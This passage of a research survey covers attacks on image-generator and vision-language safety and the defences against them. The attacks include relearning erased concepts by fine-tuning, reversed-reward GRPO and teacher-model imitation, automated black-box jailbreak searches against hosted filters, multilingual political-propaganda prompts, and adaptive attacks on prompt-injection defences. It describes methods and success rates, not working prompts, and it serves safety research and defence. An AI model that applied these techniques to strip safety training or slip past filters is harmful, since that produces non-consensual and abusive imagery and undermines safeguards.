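Further fine-tuning barely affected UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that its direct edit to a name is harder for later training to disturb. When they fine-tuned a UCE model with LoRA, they found no sign that the erased content had returned. However, UCE's stability on unsafe content means little, because 64.9 per cent of the pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning.

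A small amount of further training can bring withheld content back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, they began to reappear within 20 training steps on 250 pictures. Erased content could also appear in response to a different request. One fine-tuned model produced a car, which had been erased, when asked for an aeroplane.

To explain these results, Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a much simpler model, in which a single matrix W predicts the noise in a picture. They assume that erasure has set W to zero in the directions that represent the concept. If P is the projection onto those directions, the gradient from later training satisfies:

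$$\lVert P\,\nabla_W L \rVert \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here 1 − α_t is the weight of the noise at step t, and γ measures how much the new data's gradients overlap with the erased directions. If 1 − α_t is 0.5 and γ is 0.01, the gradient in those directions is at least 2 × 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.14 in size, so training starts to put back some of what erasure removed. In this model, any overlap always causes some return. But the result gives only a minimum, which may be tiny, and the model has one layer and no text input, so it can't predict which fine-tuning data will be risky for a real generator.

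Harmless training seems to bring back less nudity. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on harmless pictures for up to 300 steps. The original model produced nudity 97 per cent of the time when given prompts chosen to elicit it. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 6 to 15 per cent for a model erased with ESD-u, from 17 to 27 per cent for UCE and from 5 to 8 per cent for RECE. These increases matter to a developer who promised a safe model, but all three rates stayed far below the original model's. UCE's increase also shows that its resistance with names does not extend to nudity.

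Other researchers describe the problem in stronger terms. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) conclude that leading methods largely lose their effect after fine-tuning, even on data with no unsafe content. Using *SPQR*, a benchmark for this problem, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) report that such methods often break down after harmless fine-tuning. The difference from Gao and colleagues' results may come from the kind and amount of training. Without testing, a developer can't assume that erasure will survive a customer's fine-tuning.

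### Training with a reversed reward

Someone who wants the content back can train for it directly. One way is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that SafeGRPO used to make vision-language models safer. For each prompt, the model produces a group of outputs, and a judge gives output i a score r_i. GRPO converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

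Here, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose a judge scores four pictures 8, 8, 2 and 2 out of 10 for safety. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training favours the two safe pictures. If the judge scored harm instead, the same pictures might get 2, 2, 8 and 8. Every advantage would change sign, and the same algorithm would favour the harmful pictures.

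Advantages depend only on how scores differ within the group, so safety scores of 9, 9, 7 and 7 would also give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training can therefore push a model towards safer or less safe outputs even if its outputs are nearly always safe, provided that their scores differ. If all the scores were the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

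*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) applies reward-based training to image generators to make them safer. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used GRPO, a reward-based method, to remove safety training from language models and an image generator. The attacker must be able to train the model's weights but doesn't have to supply examples of harmful output, because the model generates its own.

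#### Results on an image generator

Russinovich and colleagues took a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had been safety-tuned with AlignGuard and trained it further on 200 sexual prompts. When they tested it on different sexual prompts, the share of harmful pictures rose from 56 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. Picture quality and how well the pictures matched ordinary captions hardly changed.

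The rise to nearly 90 per cent came from training on 200 prompts. The paper describes the effect of training on only 10 prompts as "qualitatively similar". In its account of the research, Microsoft mentions only the 10-prompt version and gives no percentages for images, so the two results are easy to confuse. With the same 10 prompts, an older reinforcement learning method called DDPO increased harmful output only modestly.

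A starting rate of 56 per cent means the safety training was already failing on more than half of these prompts. Liu and colleagues had reported much lower rates for AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but with different prompts and classifiers. Russinovich and colleagues also compared the retrained model only with the safety-tuned one, not with the original Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the retrained model might have returned to the original's behaviour or become more harmful than the original. They used the same classifier for rewards and evaluation, so some of the increase could come from the model learning what that classifier flags.

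#### Why text models lost more

Training on sexual prompts had a smaller and less consistent effect on violent and disturbing pictures. In text models, training on a single prompt weakened refusals across many subjects. GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, complied with 13 per cent of the harmful requests in the Sorry-Bench test before this training and 93 per cent afterwards. After training, it complied with at least 60 per cent of requests in each of the test's 44 categories, most of which were unrelated to the training prompt.

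The method worked on all 15 language models in the study, which had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and their performance on ordinary tasks generally stayed within a few per cent of its original level. But a model can comply with a request without giving useful help. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to discount empty answers, GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate after the same training was only 46 per cent.

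The training also changed how a text model judged harm. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate 100 requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after training on the single prompt. Lee and colleagues had found that refusal could weaken separately from the recognition of harm, so this kind of training may change more in the model than shifting its activations does.

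Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a text model already has broad knowledge of harmful subjects, which becomes available once the model stops refusing. An image generator may have learned some kinds of unsafe content much better than others, and its safety training may have partly suppressed particular concepts. If so, it would have to learn some of what it needs to draw violent pictures, and it can't learn that from sexual prompts.

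This explanation is plausible but untested. GRPO reinforces pictures the model can already produce, so it is poorly suited to teaching a missing concept. If training on violent prompts quickly produced violent pictures, that would suggest the model already had the knowledge and only the transfer between subjects was weak. AlignGuard's separate LoRAs may also have contributed, since undoing the safety training for one category could leave it partly intact for the others. The evidence comes from one old image generator with one kind of safety training, so it may not apply to image generators in general.

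### Using the original model as a teacher

In *Concept Score Relearning* (CSR), Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained erased models to imitate their unerased originals. CSR is roughly ESD in reverse, since a concept's name changes the original model's predictions, and CSR trains the erased model towards that change, whereas ESD trains away from it. The attacker needs the weights of both models but no outside pictures. Training took about 2.4 minutes per concept for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes for FLUX.1-dev on one data-centre GPU.

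CSR works on both designs because the model's prediction depends on the prompt, whether it predicts noise or the direction from noise to picture. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced explicit nudity before and after relearning. EraseAnything was designed for transformer-based generators such as FLUX. Tae and colleagues adapted erasure methods that had no official version for a given model.

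| Erasure method | Stable Diffusion 1.4, before | Stable Diffusion 1.4, after | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.7 | 35.8 | 3.5 | 33.3 |
| MACE | 1.8 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 58.3 |
| EraseAnything | 13.0 | 59.3 | 10.2 | 52.6 |
| Average of six methods | 8.60 | 40.29 | 7.60 | 50.47 |

CSR recovered more nudity than the other attacks in all 12 combinations of model and erasure method. It also raised the average rate of violent content from 39 to 60 per cent on Stable Diffusion and from 21 to 71 per cent on FLUX. Its success with artistic styles varied more. On FLUX, after erasure with ESD, CSR recovered Van Gogh's style only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for Picasso's.

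These results show that erasure on a newer transformer-based generator is also easy to reverse. They don't show how much of the concept had survived in the erased model, because the original model supplied the missing information during training. When Tae and colleagues trained on pictures of unrelated things instead of the original model's pictures of nudity, the success rate of relearning from ESD fell from 33.0 to 10.5 per cent on Stable Diffusion and from 38.3 to 2.8 per cent on FLUX. Much of the recovery therefore depended on training with examples of the concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity test is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because their training pictures did not show the celebrities the model began to generate again.

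CSR is also limited as a practical threat because it needs the original model. Both originals in this study are public, so someone who wants the erased content could use them directly. If a developer released only the erased version, the attacker would have no teacher model and would need another method.

Human ratings also raise doubts about the size of CSR's lead over ReFLUX, an earlier relearning attack designed for FLUX. Twenty volunteers rated how well each attack restored violence, artistic styles and other concepts, but they did not rate nudity. On a scale from 1 to 5, CSR averaged 4.62 and ReFLUX 4.52. The automatic scores showed much larger gaps for violence. With ESD on FLUX, for example, CSR scored 61 per cent and ReFLUX 26 per cent.

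### Erasure meant to survive fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues tried to make an erased model resist relearning. Their method, meta-unlearning, simulates a short period of harmful fine-tuning while the developer is still erasing the concept. It then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning would work badly. Alongside the ordinary erasure loss, it minimises a second loss, which for one small simulated step is approximately:

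$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -L_c + \tau\,\lVert g_c \rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,(g_c \cdot g_r)$$

L_c is the model's denoising error on pictures of the erased concept, and g_c is the gradient of that error. The gradient for harmless pictures is g_r, τ is the size of the simulated step, and ζ sets the weight of the last term. The first term keeps the model bad at drawing the concept. The second makes g_c smaller, so the model learns less from each fine-tuning step.

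The third term links the erased concept to harmless ones, so that learning nudity, for example, damages the model's ability to draw women. One step of harmful fine-tuning changes the error on harmless pictures by about −τ(g_c · g_r). If τ is 0.1 and g_c · g_r is −2, that error rises by 0.2. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction and intend it to make the recovered model less useful to an attacker.

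The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with training sets of harmful and harmless pictures. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced nudity. For these results, the harmful training pictures all came from a single prompt.

| Method | No fine-tuning | Harmful, 50 steps | Harmful, 300 steps | Harmless, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.3 | 23.2 | 53.5 | 14.8 |
| ESD-u with meta-unlearning | 0.0 | 4.2 | 38.0 | 4.2 |
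| UCE | 16.9 | 28.2 | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1.4 | 18.3 | 43.0 | 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 | 11.3 | 22.5 | 7.8 |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.2 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 5.6 |

Meta-unlearning worked well against harmless fine-tuning but only slowed harmful fine-tuning. After 300 steps, the protected ESD-u model produced nudity 38.0 per cent of the time. The unprotected model did so 24.7 per cent of the time after 100 steps and 45.1 per cent after 200, so the protection delayed the attacker by only 100 to 200 steps.

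The choice of erasure method made at least as much difference as meta-unlearning. After 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, RECE without meta-unlearning produced less nudity than any of the other methods did with it. This was also true when the training pictures came from several harmful prompts. Gao and colleagues don't explain RECE's advantage, but it may arise because RECE also searches for and edits other text vectors that revive the concept.

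The self-destruction also seems to be temporary. When Gao and colleagues prompted a protected UCE model for a picture of a woman after one step of harmful fine-tuning, the image had no human features. Over the next 11 steps, its pictures of women improved, although their quality remained fairly low. An attacker who noticed the damage might therefore be able to reverse some of it by continuing to train.

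Adding meta-unlearning had little effect on the quality of ordinary pictures, and a protected model could still be fine-tuned normally on harmless data. It also did little against attacks that optimise the prompt, lowering UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against RECE by only about two percentage points. A developer would need a separate defence against such attacks.

#### Preparing for many kinds of fine-tuning

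An attacker, or an ordinary customer, can choose different data, settings and parts of the network from those that the developer simulated. ResAlign, the method proposed by Li and colleagues in their paper on downstream fine-tuning, therefore simulates a range of plausible fine-tuning set-ups. To do this efficiently, it uses an approximation based on the Moreau envelope, which in general has the form:

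$$M(\theta) = \min_{\theta'} \; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\lVert \theta' - \theta \rVert^2$$

Here θ is the released model's weights, θ′ is a possible set of weights after fine-tuning, L_ft is the fine-tuning loss, and γ (unrelated to the γ in the earlier formula) sets how far the weights can move. The minimising weights fit the new data well without moving too far from θ. The developer can use them to estimate where fine-tuning might end without tracking every step. The estimate is most relevant to customers who make modest changes. Someone who trains for much longer can move the weights further than the developer allowed for.

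*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a relearning attack, DiMRA, and a defence, DiMUM. It reports that DiMRA reversed leading erasure methods based on fine-tuning and that DiMUM was more robust to it. This is a limited test of DiMUM, because its designers knew which attack it had to resist. *GIFT* (2025) also aims to protect image generators against malicious fine-tuning while preserving safe concepts.

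These methods can protect a model that anyone can download only up to a point. Even if erasure removed every trace of a concept, an attacker with suitable pictures could try to teach it to the model as new. At most, a defence could make relearning the concept as hard as learning it from scratch, or make the model resist new training in general, which would also inconvenience ordinary users.

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has more control, because it can also limit the number of training steps. Meta-unlearning considerably reduced the return of nudity after 50 steps of training, so even a defence that only delays the return of withheld content could be useful to such a company.

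### Modified generators in use

These were all laboratory experiments. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used academic benchmarks and that more research is needed on how much accidental relearning matters in real products. High attack success rates don't show how many people retrain erased models or what they do with them.

Someone who deliberately misuses a model, for example to make sexual deepfakes of real people, may not need relearning. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev are available without concept erasure, so they can add a person's likeness to a model that never had the safeguard. The harm comes from combining the generator's existing abilities with a new face, so erasing nudity from another copy of the model would not prevent it. Erasure could make more difference for a model whose developer never released an unerased version.

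When someone shares a LoRA online, one training run can serve everyone who downloads it. *LoRAShield* (2025) addresses this by editing the shared LoRA, and it needs no training data. A website that hosts LoRAs could apply such a method before publishing them, but this would not affect files that people exchange elsewhere.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also ask who is responsible when a customer's harmless fine-tuning brings erased content back. The developer may have described the model as safe, and the customer may have had no reason to expect the change. Microsoft recommends that teams run safety tests alongside the usual performance tests whenever they adapt a model. For an image generator, those tests should cover the erased content even if the new training data is unrelated to it.

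## How well do the filters around deployed systems hold?

On a hosted service, each request has to get past separate safety filters as well as the model's own training. The company can adjust those filters without retraining the model, so it can fix a weakness quickly, but published test results can soon be out of date.

### The layers of a hosted service

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, checks each request at several points, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A language model first refuses requests that break OpenAI's policies. A second model, trained to reason about safety policies, then examines the text and any uploaded image together, since a photograph and an editing instruction may each look harmless but combine into a malicious edit. If the request passes both checks, the generator draws the picture, and the second model examines it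 before the user sees it.

Training the generator itself can add another layer of protection. OpenAI says in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, that it trained the service's "thinking" mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. This resembles the safe completion that *DUAL-Bench* describes for vision-language models.

Account monitoring covers a user's behaviour over many requests. For biological risks, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to find misuse after it happens, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. Monitoring could be especially useful against automated search, because a program may need thousands of attempts and leaves a record of each one.

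The same model can have different filters depending on how people access it. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that programmers who use OpenAI's GPT-Image models directly can choose between the default moderation and a much more permissive setting. A test of one setting may therefore reveal little about the other.

### Where to set the threshold

A filter typically gives each prompt or picture a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful content, but also more harmless content. Two measures describe the result:

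$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP is the number of harmful items the filter blocks, FP is the number of harmless items it blocks, and FN is the number of harmful items it lets through. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks.

When harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It then blocks 900 harmful and 9,990 harmless requests, so its precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, is only about 8 per cent. If a lower threshold blocks 97 per cent of the harmful requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, the filter stops 70 more harmful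 requests but also almost 40,000 more harmless ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues combined FLUX.2-klein-9B, an open image generator, with OpenAI's moderation classifiers and measured how attack success changed when they varied only the threshold for blocking finished pictures. One attack program had learned to write prompts at a permissive threshold of 0.85, where 13.0 per cent of its pictures succeeded. None succeeded at a strict threshold of 0.05. A second program's success rate fell from 8.3 per cent to zero.

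A stricter threshold can therefore stop existing attacks without any change to the generator. But the researchers' own attack, run directly against the strict setting, still worked for about 3 per cent of its prompts in small trials. The results don't include how many harmless pictures the strict threshold would block, which a company would need to know before adopting it.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

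A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a classifier that scores images badly. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 generated images by hand and compared their labels with the outputs of several automatic classifiers. They wanted a reliable classifier to evaluate their attack experiments, but a filter that checks finished images has much the same task.

The table gives precision, then recall, for pictures of nudity from three image services. NudeNet and CLIP-NSFW are specialised detectors, while InternVL2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general vision-language models. The researchers gave Gemini detailed criteria that they had revised in pilot runs.

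| Classifier | DALL·E 3 (%) | GPT-Image-2 (%) | Nano Banana 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67 / 8 | 71 / 24 | 17 / 5 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25 / 11 | 63 / 57 | 28 / 77 |
| InternVL2 | 35 / 79 | 33 / 95 | 29 / 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 / 70 | 68 / 71 | 56 / 91 |

NudeNet missed at least three-quarters of the explicit pictures from every service. Xiang and colleagues had instead found that it raised too many false alarms, so its errors seem to depend on the pictures it receives. CLIP-NSFW's recall ranged from 11 to 77 per cent, which suggests that a filter tuned on one generator's pictures could perform very differently on another's. InternVL2 detected most of the explicit pictures, but about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were not clear violations. Gemini did best overall but missed about 30 per cent of the explicit pictures from both OpenAI models.

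The classifiers would probably do better on ordinary traffic, because many of the pictures came from services that had already filtered out the more obvious violations. The researchers also counted borderline pictures as harmless, so flagging one lowered a classifier's precision, even though some companies might want to block it.

The human labels were uncertain too. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between people, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and between 0.24 and 0.38 for hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence. Gemini found only 37 per cent of the violations in DALL·E 3's pictures about suicide. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what a violation looks like, which better classifiers alone won't solve.

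### Do several filters work better than one?

OpenAI's April 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 show how much each of its two main checks adds to the other. The company used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an AI grader judged ten times whether each picture broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of those pictures each check would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
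|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

A second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7 per cent of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8 per cent. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 0.127 × 0.228 = 2.9 per cent, or about 20 pictures. They missed 27, so the two checks complemented each other fairly well. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56 missed pictures, and the actual number was 58. However, OpenAI wrote these prompts in advance, and an attacker who receives feedback can look for cases where both checks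 fail.

The filters missed a much larger share of forbidden pictures in thinking mode, but the user would have received a forbidden picture in less than 1 per cent of cases in either mode. The thinking model had already answered many harmful requests with safe pictures, and the forbidden pictures it still produced were probably harder to recognise. A filter's recall therefore depends partly on the model it is used with, and lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that more forbidden pictures reach users.

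The balance between producing safe pictures and blocking also differs by subject. In OpenAI's later test of the more precise 2.5 model, Sunburst, 10.4 per cent of prompts for sexual content led to a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 89.1 per cent. For hateful content, 87.7 per cent of prompts led to a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 11.9 per cent. A weakness in the filters could therefore matter more for sexual content, where protection relies much more on blocking.

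Neither system card gives a rate for harmless requests blocked, so the results show only one side of the trade-off.

### Filters around vision-language models

Vision-language services use a similar set of safeguards. In *Multi-Faceted Attack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to defeat three of them together: the model's safety training, its system prompt (standing instructions from the company) and the filters on inputs and outputs. The attack hides a harmful instruction inside a larger task with competing aims, and another part helps the request and the answer get past the filters. Its adversarial images are optimised on a single image encoder, with no retraining for the model under attack.

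Yang and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 58.5 per cent of the time overall and 52.8 per cent of the time on commercial models, where it had a 34 per cent lead over the next-best attack. The targets included GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Llama 4, which newer models have since replaced, so these rates may not apply to current services. Still, several layers of protection were not enough to protect the models tested.

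Yang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well in training without fully learning the behaviour the score was meant to measure. They also report that their images transferred broadly to models they had not used for optimisation. This appears to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that adversarial images transferred poorly. However, the main success rates come from images and text combined, so they don't show how much the images could achieve alone.

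### Automated search against image services

Some of the most careful measurements for image services come from Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company. Their program, RISE, has only black-box access and searches for general strategies for writing prompts instead of rewording one prompt at a time. It uses the results to improve those strategies. The prompts come from a public version of the language model Qwen3-32B that had been altered to remove its refusals. An open model without its safety training can thus help to attack a service whose own weights are private.

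The main test concerned female nudity, which all the services prohibit. RISE first made 2,500 calls to each service to find strategies, then up to 1,500 more to reuse the best ones. It tried each prompt three times and counted the prompt as successful if at least one picture was explicit. Gemini judged the results first, and researchers on the team then confirmed or rejected the successes. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts.

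| Service | Search, Gemini | Search, human-verified | Reuse, Gemini | Reuse, human-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84 | 5.16 | 24.44 | 13.33 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28 | 5.72 | 15.80 | 9.47 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32 | 1.52 | 5.06 | 3.27 |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10 | 40.1 | – | – |

Human review removed more than half of the apparent successes on DALL·E 3 during the search and about a third of those on GPT-Image-2. The verified rates are more trustworthy but may be slightly low, because Gemini misses some explicit pictures, which people may never have reviewed.

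GPT-Image-2, tested at its default moderation level, held up best, letting through 3.27 per cent of prompts. At three calls per prompt, 1,500 calls cover about 500 prompts, so roughly 16 succeeded. The service stopped nearly all the attempts, but someone who wanted only one forbidden picture could still have got it.

The services were often less strict about other subjects. The next table gives estimated success rates, most of them calculated by multiplying Gemini's rate by its precision on a sample of human-labelled pictures.

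| Service | Self-injury (%) | Graphic violence (%) | Hate (%) | Suicide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 32.9 | 10.1 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 47.0 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 11.2 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 7.4 |

These estimates are rougher than the nudity results because budgets varied, two of the DALL·E 3 tests used a different model to write prompts, and some precision figures depend on one person's labels. GPT-Image-2's estimated rate was still far higher for hateful pictures than for nudity. Hateful content often depends on what a scene means, which may be harder for a filter to recognise than exposed skin.

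#### Why earlier attacks looked stronger

Earlier papers had reported much higher success rates on DALL·E 3, including 85.71 per cent for a method called FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced several older attacks and found that most had success rates at or near zero under stricter scoring. In their run of RPG-RT, for example, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, but the calibrated Gemini judge accepted only 3 of the 990 pictures, so at most 3 prompts succeeded by its scoring.

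Poor scoring therefore explains much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. The researchers didn't always have the original prompts or training data, and some attacks may have worked when first tested but failed later because OpenAI had blocked the prompts.

### Are newer image services easier to break?

White Circle repeated its test after Google and OpenAI released new image models. According to EURweb, the attack succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time against Google's Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5 per cent for Nano Banana 2. It succeeded 7.8 per cent of the time against GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, the faster of OpenAI's two new models, compared with 3.3 per cent for GPT-Image-2. The rates for the older models match the human-verified results from RISE's second phase.

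If the retest used about as many prompts as the original test, both increases are too large to be explained by chance differences in which prompts succeeded. But an automated search might also find a better strategy in one run than in another. Running several searches against each model would show how much of each increase came from luck.

In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Flare showed the user a forbidden picture less often than ChatGPT Images 2.0, for 1.41 per cent of prompts against 1.64 per cent. For sexual content, the rates were 1.04 and 2.07 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown was statistically significant. The sexual-content rates are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which Flare failed twice and the older service four times. A test that small could easily miss a real change in either direction.

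Both sets of results could be accurate because they measure different things. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, which shows how well the service handles attacks the company already knows about. RISE adapts to each service, so it can find weaknesses that a fixed set would miss. The gap was even larger for hateful pictures, where OpenAI's fixed test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 gave a failure rate of 0.36 per cent and RISE estimated 31.0 per cent for GPT-Image-2. Different definitions of a hateful picture, and RISE's three attempts per prompt, probably account for some of that gap.

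White Circle suggests two reasons for the worse results, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have prioritised new abilities over safety. *RISE* gives no direct evidence for either. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) raises a similar concern about image generators built on multimodal language models, which understand complex prompts better than diffusion models do. A filter would be at a disadvantage if it understood prompts less well than the generator, but changes to the filters could also be the cause.

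White Circle has a commercial interest in these findings. Infobae reports that the company's founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent safety tests. Such a rule could increase demand for security companies' services. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in its own evaluation. White Circle plans to publish the attack program's code, which should let others check its results, and says it has shared the results with some AI developers. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about them.

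The retest also no longer covers OpenAI's newest image service, Images 2.6, which was released on 4 November 2026 according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

### Political images

Political disinformation also depends on meaning. A politician's face and an extremist symbol may each be acceptable in a picture, but combining them could create propaganda. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes a January 2026 study that tested this with 240 prompts about 36 public figures. The researchers used the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all sent requests to the same image generator.

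The services blocked every prompt that the researchers wrote in plain English. The researchers then rewrote the prompts with indirect descriptions and a mixture of languages, chosen to make the filters less likely to recognise the political meaning. The rewritten prompts succeeded up to 86 per cent of the time on one interface, and 68 and 76 per cent on the other two. Random mixtures of languages succeeded less than 32 per cent of the time, so much of the attack's success came from choosing languages that exploited the filters' weaknesses.

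A company that tested only the English prompts would have concluded that its filter was perfect. The generator evidently interpreted the rewritten requests correctly, while the filters often failed to connect the parts of a request. The generator is now old, but the same mismatch could occur wherever a filter covers fewer languages or less context than the model it screens.

The researchers also tried two defences. Translating each prompt into the language most closely associated with its political subject reduced the attacks' success rate to between 14 and 18 per cent. A strict system instruction stopped every attack, but it also made the services reject ordinary political requests, in some cases every harmless prompt in the test.

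### Simple requests and legal duties

Some failures require no automated search. In January 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was complying with users' requests to undress people in photographs. Gold (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* that some of the pictures showed children in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Fully nude images were rare, so a filter that detected only nudity would have missed most of the harmful images.

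xAI limited image generation on its social network, X, to paying subscribers. Researchers at Copyleaks, which analyses AI-generated content, later found that Grok sometimes described a scene instead of drawing it, or drew a milder version. Another group, AI Forensics, found that Grok still handled pornographic requests differently in public posts on X and in private chats on its own website. The new safeguards had evidently not reached every route to the service equally.

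Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok was still vulnerable in July. Researchers at the security company Mindgard found a simple prompt that led it to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts, though the prompt contained no request for either. The same prompt had already worked on ChatGPT. A filter on finished images should be able to stop such an attack even when the wording looks innocent, so the failure wasn't confined to the prompt check.

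Filters that a determined attacker can defeat may still deter other people. Infobae describes a Google study of internet users in the United States, Australia and Britain. Of those who admitted making AI nudes, 20 per cent said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting. People with these motives may give up after a refusal. The study also found that much of this material circulates in private messages or stays in private storage, where other people are unlikely to detect it. Blocking an image before the user receives it is therefore more valuable than it would be if platforms could reliably find and remove copies later.

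Governments have responded with investigations and new laws. Gold reports that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, while California's attorney general and the British regulator Ofcom opened investigations. In the United States, people who make non-consensual intimate images may face fines or prison under the Take It Down Act, signed in 2025. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review. Legal penalties for harmful images that get past their filters give companies a reason to set stricter thresholds and accept blocking more harmless requests.

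## How should a robustness claim be tested?

OpenAI's fixed set of prompts and White Circle's adaptive search gave very different impressions of OpenAI's image services. Fixed sets are popular because they take little compute and are easy to repeat, but they usually make a defence look stronger than it is.

### Old attacks and new defences

The attacks in a fixed set are usually older than the defence, so a developer can train on them, or adjust the defence until they fail, without fixing the underlying weakness. For instance, VLGuard's near-zero scores on its own test set rose sharply once Chen and colleagues changed how the requests began. Attacks optimised on one model may also fail on another only because the weights differ.

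*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference adaptive attacks make by attacking 12 published defences for language models. Two defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals. The other ten defend against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an AI assistant will read, such as a web page. The defences include adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on examples of attacks, and using separate filters or secret checks.

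The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to break it. One method used gradients, and another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. A third repeatedly rewrote its most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, was 2 per cent with a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96 per cent with adaptive search. The search succeeded less often against PIGuard, a filter, but still 71 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just exploiting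 the scoring.

All this evidence comes from text models, and only the two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, concern refusals of harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. Models that accept images are unlikely to be safer, since optimising pixels is easier than searching for words. Robust erasure in image generators has shown the same pattern. AdvUnlearn resisted one attack fairly well but then failed against ReLAPSe.

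Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their study doesn't show how much effort a real attacker would need. A defence that fails their test may still be useful, and they recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attacks.

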